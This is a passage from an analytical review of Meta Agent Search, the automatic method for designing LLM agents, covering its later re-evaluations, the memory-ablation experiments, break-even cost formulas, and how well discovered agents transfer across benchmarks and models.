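Part of the MGSM gain may have come from recovering ability that a poor prompt had suppressed, in which case a better prompt might have recovered it with less computation. OPRO's result is evidence against this, since it searched for a better instruction on MGSM and found one that scored only 2.6 points above plain chain-of-thought. But OPRO changes only the instruction. *Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used MIPRO, an optimizer that also inserts worked examples taken from the model's own correct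 answers. Applied to a single agent that called Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once per question, MIPRO raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 62.3% to 79.3%, and raised the DROP score from 71.7 to 77.5. It slightly lowered scores on two coding benchmarks, so prompt tuning does not reliably improve results either.

DROP scores are especially sensitive to wording because F1 penalizes words that aren't in the reference answer. Suppose a question asks how many points a basketball team won by, and the correct answer is "4". An agent that replies "The Spurs won by 4 points" has read the passage correctly but gets only about a third of the credit. An agent whose last step asks for a short answer would score higher without reading any better. It is therefore unclear from the published scores how much of the 13.6-point gain on DROP reflects better reading.

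All the agents used the same framework and ran on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o had 30 attempts to find prompts and structures that suited that model, and the hand-written agents had no such tuning.

### The re-run with Gemini 1.5

Zhou and colleagues, at Google and the University of Cambridge, re-ran Meta Agent Search in early 2025 as a baseline for their own method, MASS. They kept the 30 iterations and started the archive with four hand-written agents. Gemini 1.5 both designed the agents and answered the questions. They scored each candidate three times on 50 to 100 validation questions to reduce noise, then scored the final agents on 100 to 200 test questions. They also gave the hand-written agents more model calls than Hu and colleagues had. Self-consistency used nine samples, and LLM Debate used three debaters for three rounds plus a judge. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks in maths,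 reading and coding.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, nine samples | 68.2 | 63.5 |
| Self-Refine | 66.9 | 63.5 |
| LLM Debate | 70.3 | 65.9 |
| Meta Agent Search | 69.7 | 64.8 |
| MASS | 78.8 | 74.3 |

With both models, Meta Agent Search scored slightly above self-consistency and slightly below debate overall. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the discovered agents beat all four hand-written agents on four of the eight benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. On the other four, they scored below the best hand-written agent, with the largest gap, 8.5 points, on a coding test.

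The 13.6-point gain does not reappear on DROP, the only benchmark these experiments share with the original ones. The discovered agent scored 73.0 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, against 74.1 for self-consistency, and 76.0 with Flash, against 74.8 for debate. MASS scored above 90 on DROP with both models, so there was still room for improvement, though less than with a weaker model.

MASS chooses from a small set of familiar structures, such as voting, reflection and debate, and tunes the prompts both before and after choosing. On DROP and MATH it chose self-consistency, so its improvement over the self-consistency baseline came from the prompts. For DROP on Gemini 1.5 Pro, it used five parallel attempts followed by a vote and scored 90.5, while the baseline used more samples and scored 74.1. On MATH, it used nine attempts and a vote, exactly the structure of the baseline, and scored 84.7% against the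 baseline's 77.3%.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the meta agent keeps proposing more complicated structures while neglecting the prompts inside them. They had an interest in showing that their own method wins, and a different implementation of the older method might have done better. But their results agree with what the original experiments with OPRO suggested. On some benchmarks, changing the wording of prompts improves results more than changing the structure, and a search that can change both may mostly change the less useful one.

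The discovered agents also processed more text. In Zhou and colleagues' cost comparison, one used about 11,200 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with about 4,600 for nine-sample self-consistency. The search cost $5.61, a small fraction of what Hu and colleagues paid the year before.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested Meta Agent Search with newer models on harder questions. They compared it and five other systems that design agents automatically against self-consistency with five samples. Their GPQA test was the same size as the original one. HLE-Maths consists of the maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. SWE-Bench Lite consists of bugs to fix in real Python projects, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions that require searching a fixed collection of over 100,000 documents. They built the fifth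 benchmark, SMFR, themselves. Each SMFR question provides tables of share prices and lists of trades, and the task is to work out which of several investors could first have reached a profit target.

Each cell below lists the Meta Agent Search score first and the self-consistency score second. An asterisk marks a search with fewer than 30 iterations.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 |
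|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 44.4 / 54.6 | 71.5 / 71.5 | 85.2 / 87.4 |
| HLE-Maths | 3.8 / 4.8 | 7.9 / 13.9 | 34.6 / 33.9* |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 9.0 / 22.0* | not run | 27.2 / 57.1* |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 57.2 / 67.3 | 56.2 / 70.4 | 67.6 / 83.9* |
| SMFR | 14.8 / 22.1* | 23.6 / 26.1 | 20.2 / 57.0* |

Meta Agent Search did worse than self-consistency in 12 of the 14 settings. It tied in one and did better in one, by 0.7 points, or about one question out of 168. In 11 settings it did worse than even a single chain-of-thought call.

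It is odd that the search lost to a single call, because the standard archive already contains chain-of-thought and self-consistency. If the archive started that way here too, the search could have roughly matched those methods by returning one of its starting agents. Noise in the validation scores is a likely reason it didn't. Jwalapuram and colleagues used 32 validation questions, or 16 for SMFR. With 32 questions and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is over six points, so a weak agent can easily score higher than a good one. Some candidates may also have been very weak, as some were in El and colleagues' replication.

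The GPQA results don't support the expectation that better models would bring larger gains on science questions. The discovered agent led by 3.0 points with GPT-3.5, but it trailed self-consistency by 10.2 points with GPT-4o and by 2.1 with GPT-5. Changing the model raised scores far more than redesigning the agent did. A single chain-of-thought call to GPT-5 scored 87.1%, compared with 34.6% for the best agent that GPT-4o designed for GPT-3.5.

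#### How far the comparison is fair

To save money, Jwalapuram and colleagues cut some searches short in their re-evaluation, and longer searches might have found better agents. They stopped at 15 iterations for GPT-5 on HLE-Maths, ten on BrowseComp-Plus and SMFR, and five on SWE-Bench Lite, and also shortened two of the GPT-4o searches. But in the eight settings that had the full 30 iterations, Meta Agent Search lost seven times and drew once, and its only win came from a shortened search.

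The re-evaluation also used the same model as designer and executor. A designer that is stronger than the executor, as GPT-4o was in the original experiments, can put some of its own knowledge into the prompts and code. GPT-5 has no such advantage when it designs agents for itself. The re-evaluation is therefore a poor guide to how much a strong designer can help a cheap model, but a better test of the more ambitious use, which is improving on a model's own best performance.

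Another problem is that Jwalapuram and colleagues ran the chain-of-thought and self-consistency baselines separately for the different systems and reported the best score they observed. This favours the baselines through the same kind of selection that they criticize in the original paper. With GPT-5, picking the best of six equally good runs on the 268 BrowseComp-Plus questions would inflate the score by at most about three points. That is far too little to explain the 16.3-point gap on that benchmark, but enough to put the 2.1-point gap on GPQA in doubt. Picking the best of 30 equally good agents by their scores on 166 GPQA questions, as under the original paper's selection rule, would add about five or six points at GPT-5's level of accuracy, so the narrow loss could have appeared as a win.

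On BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5, Meta Agent Search cost $650 and self-consistency cost $67. The $650 includes the search, which someone who used the agent for months would pay for only once. The search would still be worth that expense only if the discovered agent answered more questions correctly than self-consistency, and on this benchmark it answered fewer.

On BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5, Meta Agent Search and the five other automatic systems all lost to self-consistency, and Meta Agent Search did worst. Two of the other systems, MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra, came from some of the same researchers who ran the comparison, so the team was not simply promoting its own work. On HLE-Maths with GPT-5, however, five of the six automatic systems beat self-consistency. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that complicated designs may help only when the underlying model is already capable enough to use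 them.

#### What the better agents had in common

To see which parts of the designs helped, Jwalapuram and colleagues sorted the agents from their searches by the patterns in their code, such as voting, verification and aggregation. Voting over several samples had the clearest positive association with the score. On GPQA, agents that included it averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the average for all agents. More specialized forms of coordination made almost no difference. The result for voting is only a small correlation, but it fits the earlier evidence from the winning ARC agent, whose five independent attempts probably mattered more than its panel of experts.

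Meta Agent Search missed a much better agent on SMFR, where each investor's profits can be calculated separately. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote an agent by hand that uses this structure. One model call turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. Other calls find the relevant prices and do the calculations for each investor in parallel, and Python code compares the results. With GPT-5, this agent answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.0% for self-consistency and 20.2% for Meta Agent Search.

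Any such agent can be written in Python, so it was in the search space. The comparison was uneven, because the people who wrote the agent had also designed the benchmark and knew its structure, while the GPT-5 search had ten iterations and 16 validation questions. With GPT-OSS-120B the search had its full 30 iterations, and the ranking was the same, with the hand-written agent at 36.1%, self-consistency at 26.1% and Meta Agent Search at 23.6%. With GPT-4o the expert design hardly helped, scoring 22.6% against 22.1% for self-consistency, because the model made too many mistakes in finding prices and calculating. Good design can therefore help a great deal once the model is able to carry out the steps, but the search did not find such a design in these runs.

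### When the search picks an agent it was given

*RA-MoWE* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an adapted version of Meta Agent Search as a baseline for its own system, which groups questions by the kind of agent that answers them best. On the main test of 300 maths, science and programming questions, GPT-4o mini scored 28.7% when asked directly and 20.4% with agents from the search. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.9% when asked directly and 24.9% with agents from the search. On 200 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o mini solved 20% with either approach.

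The Haiku result probably reflects a fault in the implementation more than a weakness of the method. The search selected an agent called Self-Refine. Cheng and colleagues' separate version of self-refinement scored 68.1% with Haiku on the same questions, 43 points higher. Two programs built on the same idea should not differ by that much. An overloaded processor had also distorted the first round of scores on coding questions, so the researchers rescored all eight archived agents and chose a new winner. Although this choice was based on cleaner data, the new winner scored 24.9% on the test, compared with 40.8% for the earlier one.

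The adaptation was also a reduced version of the original. The same small model wrote the agents and answered the questions. On the bug-fixing tasks, it could only rewrite the prompts within a fixed procedure, not the program itself. These scores are weak evidence of how well the full method would do with Haiku or GPT-4o mini.

Self-Refine, one of the winners, is a hand-written design. On the bug-fixing tasks, the search began with three prompts and ran for five generations, and the best-scoring prompt at the end was one of the original three, a chain-of-thought prompt.

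## Whether the meta agent learns from its earlier agents, and at what cost

During a run, one discovered agent can influence the next only if GPT-4o reads its code and score in the archive. If reading the archive helps, the search should find better agents than GPT-4o would have written without it. Otherwise, the search amounts to asking a capable model for 30 designs and keeping the best. Hu and colleagues did not make this comparison, but El and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse with the full archive than with no record of its own earlier agents.

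### Three ways of filling the prompt

El and colleagues kept the original models, the 30 iterations and the seven hand-written starting agents, and changed only which stored agents GPT-4o sees when it writes the next one. In the cumulative condition, the original method, it sees all of them. In the parallel condition it sees only the seven starting agents, so no discovered agent can affect another. In the evolutionary condition it sees the seven agents with the highest scores so far. The parallel and evolutionary prompts are identical until a discovered agent outscores one of the starting seven.

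The researchers ran each condition three times per benchmark. During the search, they scored agents on validation sets of the original size. They then tested the agent with the highest validation score on 200 new questions (160 on GPQA), which avoids inflating the test score by using it to choose the winner. The table gives the average test score over the three runs, with the spread between runs in brackets.

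| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Cumulative (all earlier agents) | Parallel (starting seven only) | Evolutionary (best seven so far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 (1.3) | 71.9 (3.2) | 72.6 (7.8) | 73.2 (5.1) |
| MGSM | 38.4 (2.8) | 41.2 (4.8) | 51.8 (7.6) | 53.5 (2.0) |
| MMLU | 62.8 (2.3) | 66.2 (4.2) | 67.8 (0.8) | 65.8 (3.3) |
| GPQA | 30.0 (2.4) | 29.7 (2.7) | 31.3 (0.0) | 28.5 (3.1) |
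| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The parallel searches beat the cumulative ones on all four benchmarks, by 10.6 points on MGSM and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on the others. The cumulative searches also fell well short of the original results. They improved on the best starting agent by 2.8 points on MGSM and 7.1 points on DROP, while Hu and colleagues had reported gains of 14.4 and 13.6 points. The best starting agent scored about the same on MGSM in both papers (38.4% and 39.0%), so the difference comes from the agents GPT-4o wrote.

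Most of the gap between the averages comes from MGSM. Without it, the cumulative, parallel and evolutionary averages are 55.9, 57.2 and 55.8, which are too close to rank with three runs each. On MGSM, the parallel approach leads the cumulative one by 10.6 points and the evolutionary approach leads it by 12.3. If the figures in brackets are standard deviations, the standard errors of these leads are about five and three points, so the evolutionary lead is more certain. The results therefore don't suggest that reading every earlier agent helps, and they give fairly good evidence that it hurts on MGSM.

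El and colleagues conclude that selective memory improves on no memory. Their validation scores support this only weakly, with the best evolutionary agents averaging 60.3 and the best parallel ones 60.0. On the test questions, the parallel agents scored higher overall. The evolutionary searches did better than the parallel ones on DROP and MGSM but worse on MMLU and GPQA, where they also scored slightly below the cumulative searches. Selective memory may suit some tasks, but these runs don't show a general advantage over ignoring earlier discoveries.

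### Why the full archive might do harm

The cumulative searches produced weak agents overall, not just weak winners. On MGSM, the 15 best agents from each search averaged 22.4% on the validation questions, compared with 39.8% in the parallel condition. On GPQA they averaged 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though these were the better half of the agents. The GPQA runs had a spread of 13.2 points. Two ordinary runs averaging about 28% and one averaging about 6% would produce those figures, so one search may have filled up with programs that hardly worked.

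This could happen because the archive keeps failures, whose mistakes GPT-4o may copy. Prompt length is another possible cause, since by the last iteration the cumulative prompt contains 36 programs and the other two contain seven each. The instruction to write something "interestingly new" could also contribute, because an agent that has to differ from 36 others has fewer simple designs left than one that has to differ from seven.

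The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the evolutionary prompt is shorter than the cumulative one and also contains better agents. A fourth condition, with seven stored agents chosen at random, would show how much of the difference comes from length alone.

### Stepping stones, empty archives and early peaks

These results weaken but don't refute the explanation that later agents succeed by combining earlier "stepping stones". Hu and colleagues based that explanation on ARC, which El and colleagues did not test. Ideas from earlier agents might be more useful on ARC, where agents can run their programs on solved examples.

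However, a series of improvements during a search does not by itself show that the meta agent learns from its earlier agents. If GPT-4o wrote 25 agents without learning anything, and their scores were random draws from the same distribution, the first agent would set a record by default, the second would beat it half the time, the third would beat both a third of the time, and so on. On average, about 3.8 of the 25 agents would set a record, and a chart of those records would look like steady progress.

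The parallel condition keeps the hand-written agents and hides the discovered ones from GPT-4o. The experiment that started from an empty archive did the reverse, removing the hand-written agents and letting discovered ones accumulate. On MGSM, the empty start scored 14.1 points higher than the usual one. El and colleagues' cumulative and parallel runs on MGSM had spreads of 4.8 and 7.6 points, which suggests that two single searches of the same kind would typically differ by roughly 7 to 11 points through luck alone. The empty start's advantage is larger than that, but chance could still explain it.

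Jwalapuram and colleagues examined how scores changed over several searches on GPQA with GPT-5. Validation accuracy often peaked early, then fell or levelled off. They concluded that the good agents came from "lucky" iterations rather than accumulated improvement, and suggested that the steadier rise on ARC in the original paper came from choosing agents by test score.

The curves fit that explanation, although an early peak is weak evidence by itself. With no learning, the best of 30 agents would appear among the first ten a third of the time. Even if the meta agent were learning somewhat, scores would fluctuate because the validation set was small and the search is meant to try unusual designs. GPT-5 also does so well on GPQA with a single call that scores have little room to rise. A better test of learning would compare the average quality of early and late agents over many runs.

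### A memoryless search on competition maths

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) went further than the parallel condition by removing the loop. They repeatedly asked a model for agent designs with the same prompt, tested 50 of them, and kept the one with the best validation score. They compared this method with Meta Agent Search and with ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate system that evolves programs, on questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Each agent used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to answer the questions, with up to ten calls per question.

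On the first measurement, random sampling appeared to do best of the three searches, but all three scored below a plain majority vote. Their agents also dropped by more than ten points between the 2024 questions used for the search and the 2025 questions used for the test, while majority voting dropped by about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain majority voting's drop. Selecting agents on noisy scores would explain the rest of the agents' drop. When the researchers ran the chosen agents ten times instead of three, the agents' validation scores fell, and random sampling and ShinkaEvolve tied.

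The comparison with Meta Agent Search doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the two methods used different models to design agents. Meta Agent Search used GPT-4o, while the random sampler used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model. Gideoni and colleagues also tried Gemini in Meta Agent Search, but it did worse, often because its agents failed when they tried to draw plots or run code.

They got a clearer improvement from better measurement. They gave every agent a small first test, then re-tested the most promising ones on more attempts. Random sampling then found an agent about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. The search still had no memory and only picked out good agents more reliably from those it already had.

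### Searches in which history does help

Other systems do benefit from their past work, so the results above don't show that meta agents in general are better off without memory. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) withheld scores from two systems that choose which earlier programs to build on. Without scores, the agents stayed weak and improved little on DROP and HotpotQA, another question-answering benchmark. With scores from a random subset of the questions, they were nearly as good as with scores from all 300. Most of the improvement came in the early iterations, even when feedback was available.

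The form of the history also seems to matter. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) searched for harnesses, programs that manage what a model reads and remembers. Their designer was Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It could open the code, scores and execution logs of every earlier candidate, and it chose which files to read instead of receiving them all in one prompt. On text-classification tasks, median accuracy was 50.0% with full access and 34.6% when the designer had only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%.

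Meta Agent Search gives GPT-4o no such logs, which may be one reason its archive helps so little. But the designer in Lee and colleagues' system is also far more capable than GPT-4o. They believe their approach became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved greatly, so it might not have worked in a 2024 search.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), on the automatic design of reward functions, offers further evidence for full access to the history. Nearly every restriction on the history made the search worse, including rules that retrieved only the records most similar to the current problem. In *Hyperagents*, removing the archive also ended meaningful improvement, but each new agent replaced its predecessor even if the new one was worse. This can't happen in the parallel condition, because GPT-4o always returns to the same seven working agents.

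Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the closest match to El and colleagues' result in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. They studied AI agents that repeatedly improve one program, such as a solver for a programming contest. As the history grew, the agents made smaller edits and reasoned less before each one. After a single agent had stopped making progress, the researchers gave it 30 more attempts. Continuing with its history, it raised its score by 1.6% at a cost of $6.66. A fresh agent that started with only the best program raised the score by 4.5% for $3.44. A team of four agents gained 1.4% with its history and 9.2% without it.

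The agents in Tan and colleagues' experiments kept a long conversation that included their own reasoning, whereas GPT-4o in Meta Agent Search receives only stored programs, explanations and scores. But the remedy resembles the evolutionary condition, since both keep the best work and discard the rest.

Two of the three original researchers have since worked on a meta agent that sees only a sample of earlier designs instead of all of them. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes this meta agent, which designs memory systems for other agents and also reads logs of how the sampled designs ran. The search is more likely to draw designs with higher success rates and less likely to draw those it has already drawn often, so promising designs get attention without crowding out the others.

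### Whether the agents complement each other

A search that doesn't improve over time could still be useful if it produced agents with different strengths. A program could then send each question to the agent most likely to answer it. El and colleagues tested for this by recording which validation questions each agent got right and comparing the records in pairs. Their measure, cosine similarity, works out simply when every answer is either right or wrong:

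similarity = questions both agents got right ÷ √(questions A got right × questions B got right)

If two agents each answer 64 of 128 questions correctly, with 48 of those questions in common, the similarity is 48/64, or 0.75. If their successes were unrelated, they would have about 32 in common, and the similarity would be 0.5.

The agents behaved much alike, and the evolutionary searches generally produced the most similar ones. Designs that descend from the same seven parents tend to succeed on the same questions. The cumulative searches, which use the full archive, produced the least similar agents, but this may be partly because more of those agents were poor. The similarity measure rises with accuracy: two unrelated agents that are each right 90% of the time have a similarity of 0.9, while two that are each right 30% of the time have a similarity of 0.3. El and colleagues acknowledge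 this bias and report similar trends with a second measure, which counts the questions on which two agents' results differ.

They also counted the questions that at least one agent answered correctly, pooling the 90 agents from each method's three runs. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this coverage was 95.9% for the parallel searches, 94.4% for the evolutionary ones and 94.2% for the cumulative ones. The differences are small, and high coverage is little evidence of skill on multiple-choice questions, because ten agents guessing independently among four options would cover about 94% of them. On GPQA, the 90 cumulative agents covered only 91.9%, which means they shared many of their mistakes. A program choosing among the agents would also need to know in advance which one was right, which coverage doesn't measure.

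### When a discovered agent pays for itself

A search costs money before the agent answers its first real question. El and colleagues write the total cost of using an agent on *n* questions as

total cost = *C*₀ + *n* × *c*,

where *C*₀ is the cost of designing and testing all the agents in the search and *c* is the winner's cost per question. For a hand-written agent they set *C*₀ to zero. They then ask how many questions it takes before the discovered agent has the lower cost per correct answer.

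Let *a* be an agent's accuracy, and let the subscripts *d* and *h* stand for discovered and hand-written. The costs per correct answer are equal when

(*C*₀ + *n* × *c*_d) / (*n* × *a*_d) = *c*_h / *a*_h,

which gives

*n* = *C*₀ / (*c*_h × *a*_d / *a*_h − *c*_d).

Suppose a hand-written agent costs 3 cents per question and is right 60% of the time, so each correct answer costs 5 cents. A discovered agent costs 3.4 cents per question and is right 72% of the time. At 5 cents per correct answer, that accuracy is worth 3.6 cents per question, so the discovered agent saves 0.2 cents per question. If the search cost $30, it would recover its cost after 15,000 questions. If the discovered agent cost 3.6 cents per question, it would save nothing and the search would never recover its cost.

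In the experiments, only agents from the parallel searches broke even, and only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions. The original method, with the full archive, therefore didn't pay for itself on any of the four benchmarks. On average, its agents were also the most expensive to run, followed by those from the evolutionary searches, those from the parallel searches, and the hand-written agents.

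The formula also explains why the largest gain in accuracy did not pay off. On MGSM, the parallel searches raised accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, a factor of 1.35. At those scores, the discovered agents would have broken even eventually if they had cost less than 35% more per question than the best starting agent, but they evidently cost more than that. On DROP, they could cost only about 12% more, and the winning agents stayed within that limit.

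Cost per correct answer is a narrow standard. As El and colleagues note, it fits tasks where a user can easily check answers and retry the wrong ones. A user who cannot tell which answers are wrong may be willing to pay twice as much for an agent that makes fewer mistakes, so the MGSM agents could be worth having for that user. Lower prices alone don't change the result much. If every model call became ten times cheaper, the design cost and the saving per question would both fall tenfold, and the break-even point would stay at 15,000 questions.

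Testing most agents on fewer questions would reduce the cost. Running 30 agents on 128 questions each means answering 3,840 questions before the best agent is put to use. Luo and colleagues tested most candidates on a fifth of the questions and used some of the tests they saved to compare the finalists more carefully. This took about half as many tests as scoring every candidate in full, and the chosen agents did better on average in most settings.

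The calculation also assumes that the same agent and executor model stay in use for all 15,000 questions. Someone who replaced GPT-3.5 after 5,000 questions would have to pay for a new search, unless the old agent also worked well with the new model.

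## Whether discovered agents carry over to other domains and models

The cost of a search matters less if the winning agent also works on tasks and models that the search never used. Hu and colleagues report the "surprising result" that discovered agents "maintain superior performance even when transferred across domains and models", and they take this as a sign of robustness and generality.

Three things could carry over from a search. One is an agent's code, which someone could run unchanged on new questions or with a new executor model. Another is a design pattern, which a programmer could implement from scratch for a new task. The last is skill at designing, which would make later searches faster or better.

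An agent's design pattern can suit a new domain even when its code doesn't. The Divide and Conquer Agent, which GPT-4o wrote for GPQA, splits a question into sub-problems, has a different expert solve each one, and combines the solutions. That pattern could suit almost any subject and might help with reading comprehension, but this program probably wouldn't. Its code names experts in physics, chemistry and biology plus one generalist, and it assigns sub-problems in that order, so the first always goes to the physicist. Each expert receives only its own sub-problem, not the original question. On a DROP question about a basketball game, the Physics Expert would have to work without the passage unless the first call had copied the relevant lines into the sub-problem.

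The original experiments tested only whether the discovered agents' code transfers. They did not test whether design skill transfers, because the search started afresh on each benchmark. Hu and colleagues present the results as evidence that the "building blocks and design patterns" generalize, but a program's success doesn't show which of its parts was responsible. The agents moved to new domains all came from MGSM, where the search had produced its largest gain, and the agents moved to new models all came from ARC. The best ARC agent could not run on the other benchmarks without changes, because it calls functions that exist only in the ARC version of the framework.

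### From multilingual maths to other domains

Hu and colleagues took the three best agents from the MGSM search and ran them on seven other benchmarks, still with GPT-3.5. Four of these are maths benchmarks: GSM8K, GSM-Hard, which contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers, and SVAMP and ASDiv, which contain mostly simpler word problems. Where a search was also run on the benchmark itself, the last column of the table gives the score of the best agent it found.

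| Benchmark | Best hand-written agent | Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture | Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop | Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop | Agent searched there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (source) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K | 43.6 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | none |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 27.6 | none |
| SVAMP | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 | none |
| ASDiv | 89.2 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.8 | none |
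| DROP | 65.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 34.6 |

#### Within maths

The claim clearly holds on GSM8K and GSM-Hard, where even the weakest of the three agents beat the best hand-written one by 20.9 and 9.6 points, far more than chance would explain.

But both benchmarks are close to MGSM. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, which consists of the first 250 GSM8K test questions and professional translations of them into ten other languages. The search therefore chose these agents for their scores on GSM8K problems, mostly in translation, and some of the English questions in the transfer test may be the same problems. GSM-Hard also comes from GSM8K. These two results mainly show that the agents still work in English and with larger numbers.

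The discovered agents' lead over the best hand-written agent grew from 14.4 points on MGSM, which is multilingual, to 25.9 on GSM8K, which is in English. The agents seem to help with the multi-step arithmetic itself, since their lead should have shrunk in English if their main strength were coping with different languages. Some of the lead may instead come from the weak GPT-3.5 baselines on these problems.

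SVAMP and ASDiv are a better test of transfer within maths because their questions come from other sources. The best transferred agents led by 4.1 and 2.6 points. Those leads look small next to the one on GSM8K, but the hand-written agents had fewer errors left to correct. A fairer comparison is the share of the best hand-written agent's errors that the best transferred agent removed:

share removed = (transferred score − baseline score) ÷ (100 − baseline score).

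This comes to 46% on GSM8K, 16% on GSM-Hard, 19% on SVAMP, and 24% on both ASDiv and MGSM itself. By this measure GSM8K is the exception, and the agents did about as well on the less closely related problems as on GSM-Hard.

The leads on SVAMP and ASDiv are less certain. If the agents' errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 3.8 points on SVAMP and about 2.8 on ASDiv. The SVAMP lead is just above its margin, and the ASDiv lead is just below. But all three transferred agents beat all seven hand-written ones on both benchmarks, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

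#### Outside maths

On DROP, the three agents scored between 70.4 and 71.9, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-written agent. They also scored slightly above OPRO, the prompt optimizer, which reached 69.1 after tuning its prompt on DROP itself. They did not match the agent from the DROP search, which scored 79.4. The part of that agent's advantage that the best maths agent kept is

share kept = (transferred − baseline) ÷ (searched there − baseline) = 6.1 ÷ 13.6,

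or about 45%.

Hu and colleagues think agents built for maths also do well at reading because they use general design patterns. The scoring rule may also contribute. MGSM answers are bare numbers, so a search on MGSM favours agents that finish with a short answer, and DROP's F1 score penalizes extra words. Such agents could gain points on DROP without reading any better. However, each DROP question came with a worked example that showed every agent the expected answer format, which weakens this explanation. Separate scores for numerical and other answers would help to settle the question, but the paper gives only the overall average.

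On MMLU, the three transferred agents did about as well as the seven hand-written ones, averaging 64.7 against 65.0. One transferred agent beat the best hand-written agent by 1.1 points, and the other two scored below it. The Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture, which ranked first on MGSM, scored below all seven hand-written agents.

On GPQA, all three agents scored below at least five of the seven hand-written agents. The best of the three scored 29.9%. The gaps are within the margins of error, so the three may be no worse than the hand-written agents, but there is no sign that they are better.

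Hu and colleagues describe these results more favourably in the main text than in the appendix. In the main text, they write that the maths agents still outperform the baselines outside maths, and the table there omits GPQA. In the appendix, they include GPQA and write that the agents "match" the baselines on it. Even in the appendix, they count MMLU as a success because one agent leads by 1.1 points. MMLU and GPQA are also the two benchmarks where searching on the benchmark itself brought little clear improvement, so transferred agents had little advantage to carry over.

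The domain tests avoid most of the selection bias in the original scores, because an agent's luck on MGSM has no effect on its MMLU score. Some bias remains because the best agent in each group is chosen after the test. On 800 MMLU questions, the best of three equally good agents would score about 1.4 points above its true accuracy, and the best of seven about 2.2 points. Comparing the best transferred agent with the best hand-written one therefore slightly favours the hand-written agents, because there are more of them. This makes the transferred agents' leads on DROP and GSM8K more convincing.

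### From GPT-3.5 to other models

To test transfer between models, Hu and colleagues ran the three best ARC agents on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-3.5. These three models date from March to June 2024. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
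| Self-consistency | 8.0 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| LLM Debate | 4.0 | 1.7 | 19.0 | 24.7 |
| Self-Refine | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Quality-Diversity | 7.0 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 31.7 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement Agent | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

At least one discovered agent beat all the hand-written ones on every model. The Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, which had ranked first on GPT-3.5, scored slightly below Self-Refine on both Claude models, with 15 correct answers against 19 on Haiku and 116 against 118 on Sonnet, out of 300 attempts each. The Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent, which had ranked third, came first on all three new models. The claim that discovered agents "consistently outperform" hand-written ones is true of the second-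 and third-ranked agents but not of the first-ranked one.

Someone who searched with GPT-3.5, kept only the top agent and then switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have done no better than with Self-Refine. The ranking on GPT-3.5 was unreliable because the three agents scored almost the same, with 41, 40 and 38 correct answers. Testing several of the top agents on the new model would have found the better one, but would have required another evaluation.

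#### Why the order changed

Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needs a complex feedback mechanism because it is worse at judging and refining its own answers. They argue that more advanced models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. The results for the hand-written agents give this some support. Self-Refine beat plain chain-of-thought by 0.7 points on GPT-3.5, 5.3 on GPT-4o and 14.0 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so stronger models seem to gain more from revising their work.

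Two details fit the explanation less well. On GPT-3.5, the agent with complex feedback beat the simpler one by only three correct answers, which is too few to conclude that GPT-3.5 needs complexity. The order also changed on Claude 3 Haiku, which was not the more advanced model on these puzzles. It did worse than GPT-3.5 with all five hand-written agents.

Two faults in the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent suggest another explanation. Its code scrambles the reviewers' comments and discards most of the expert feedback. A weak model might make little use of good advice anyway, so a strong model would lose more when the advice is scrambled. A simple test would be to fix both faults and run the agent again on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

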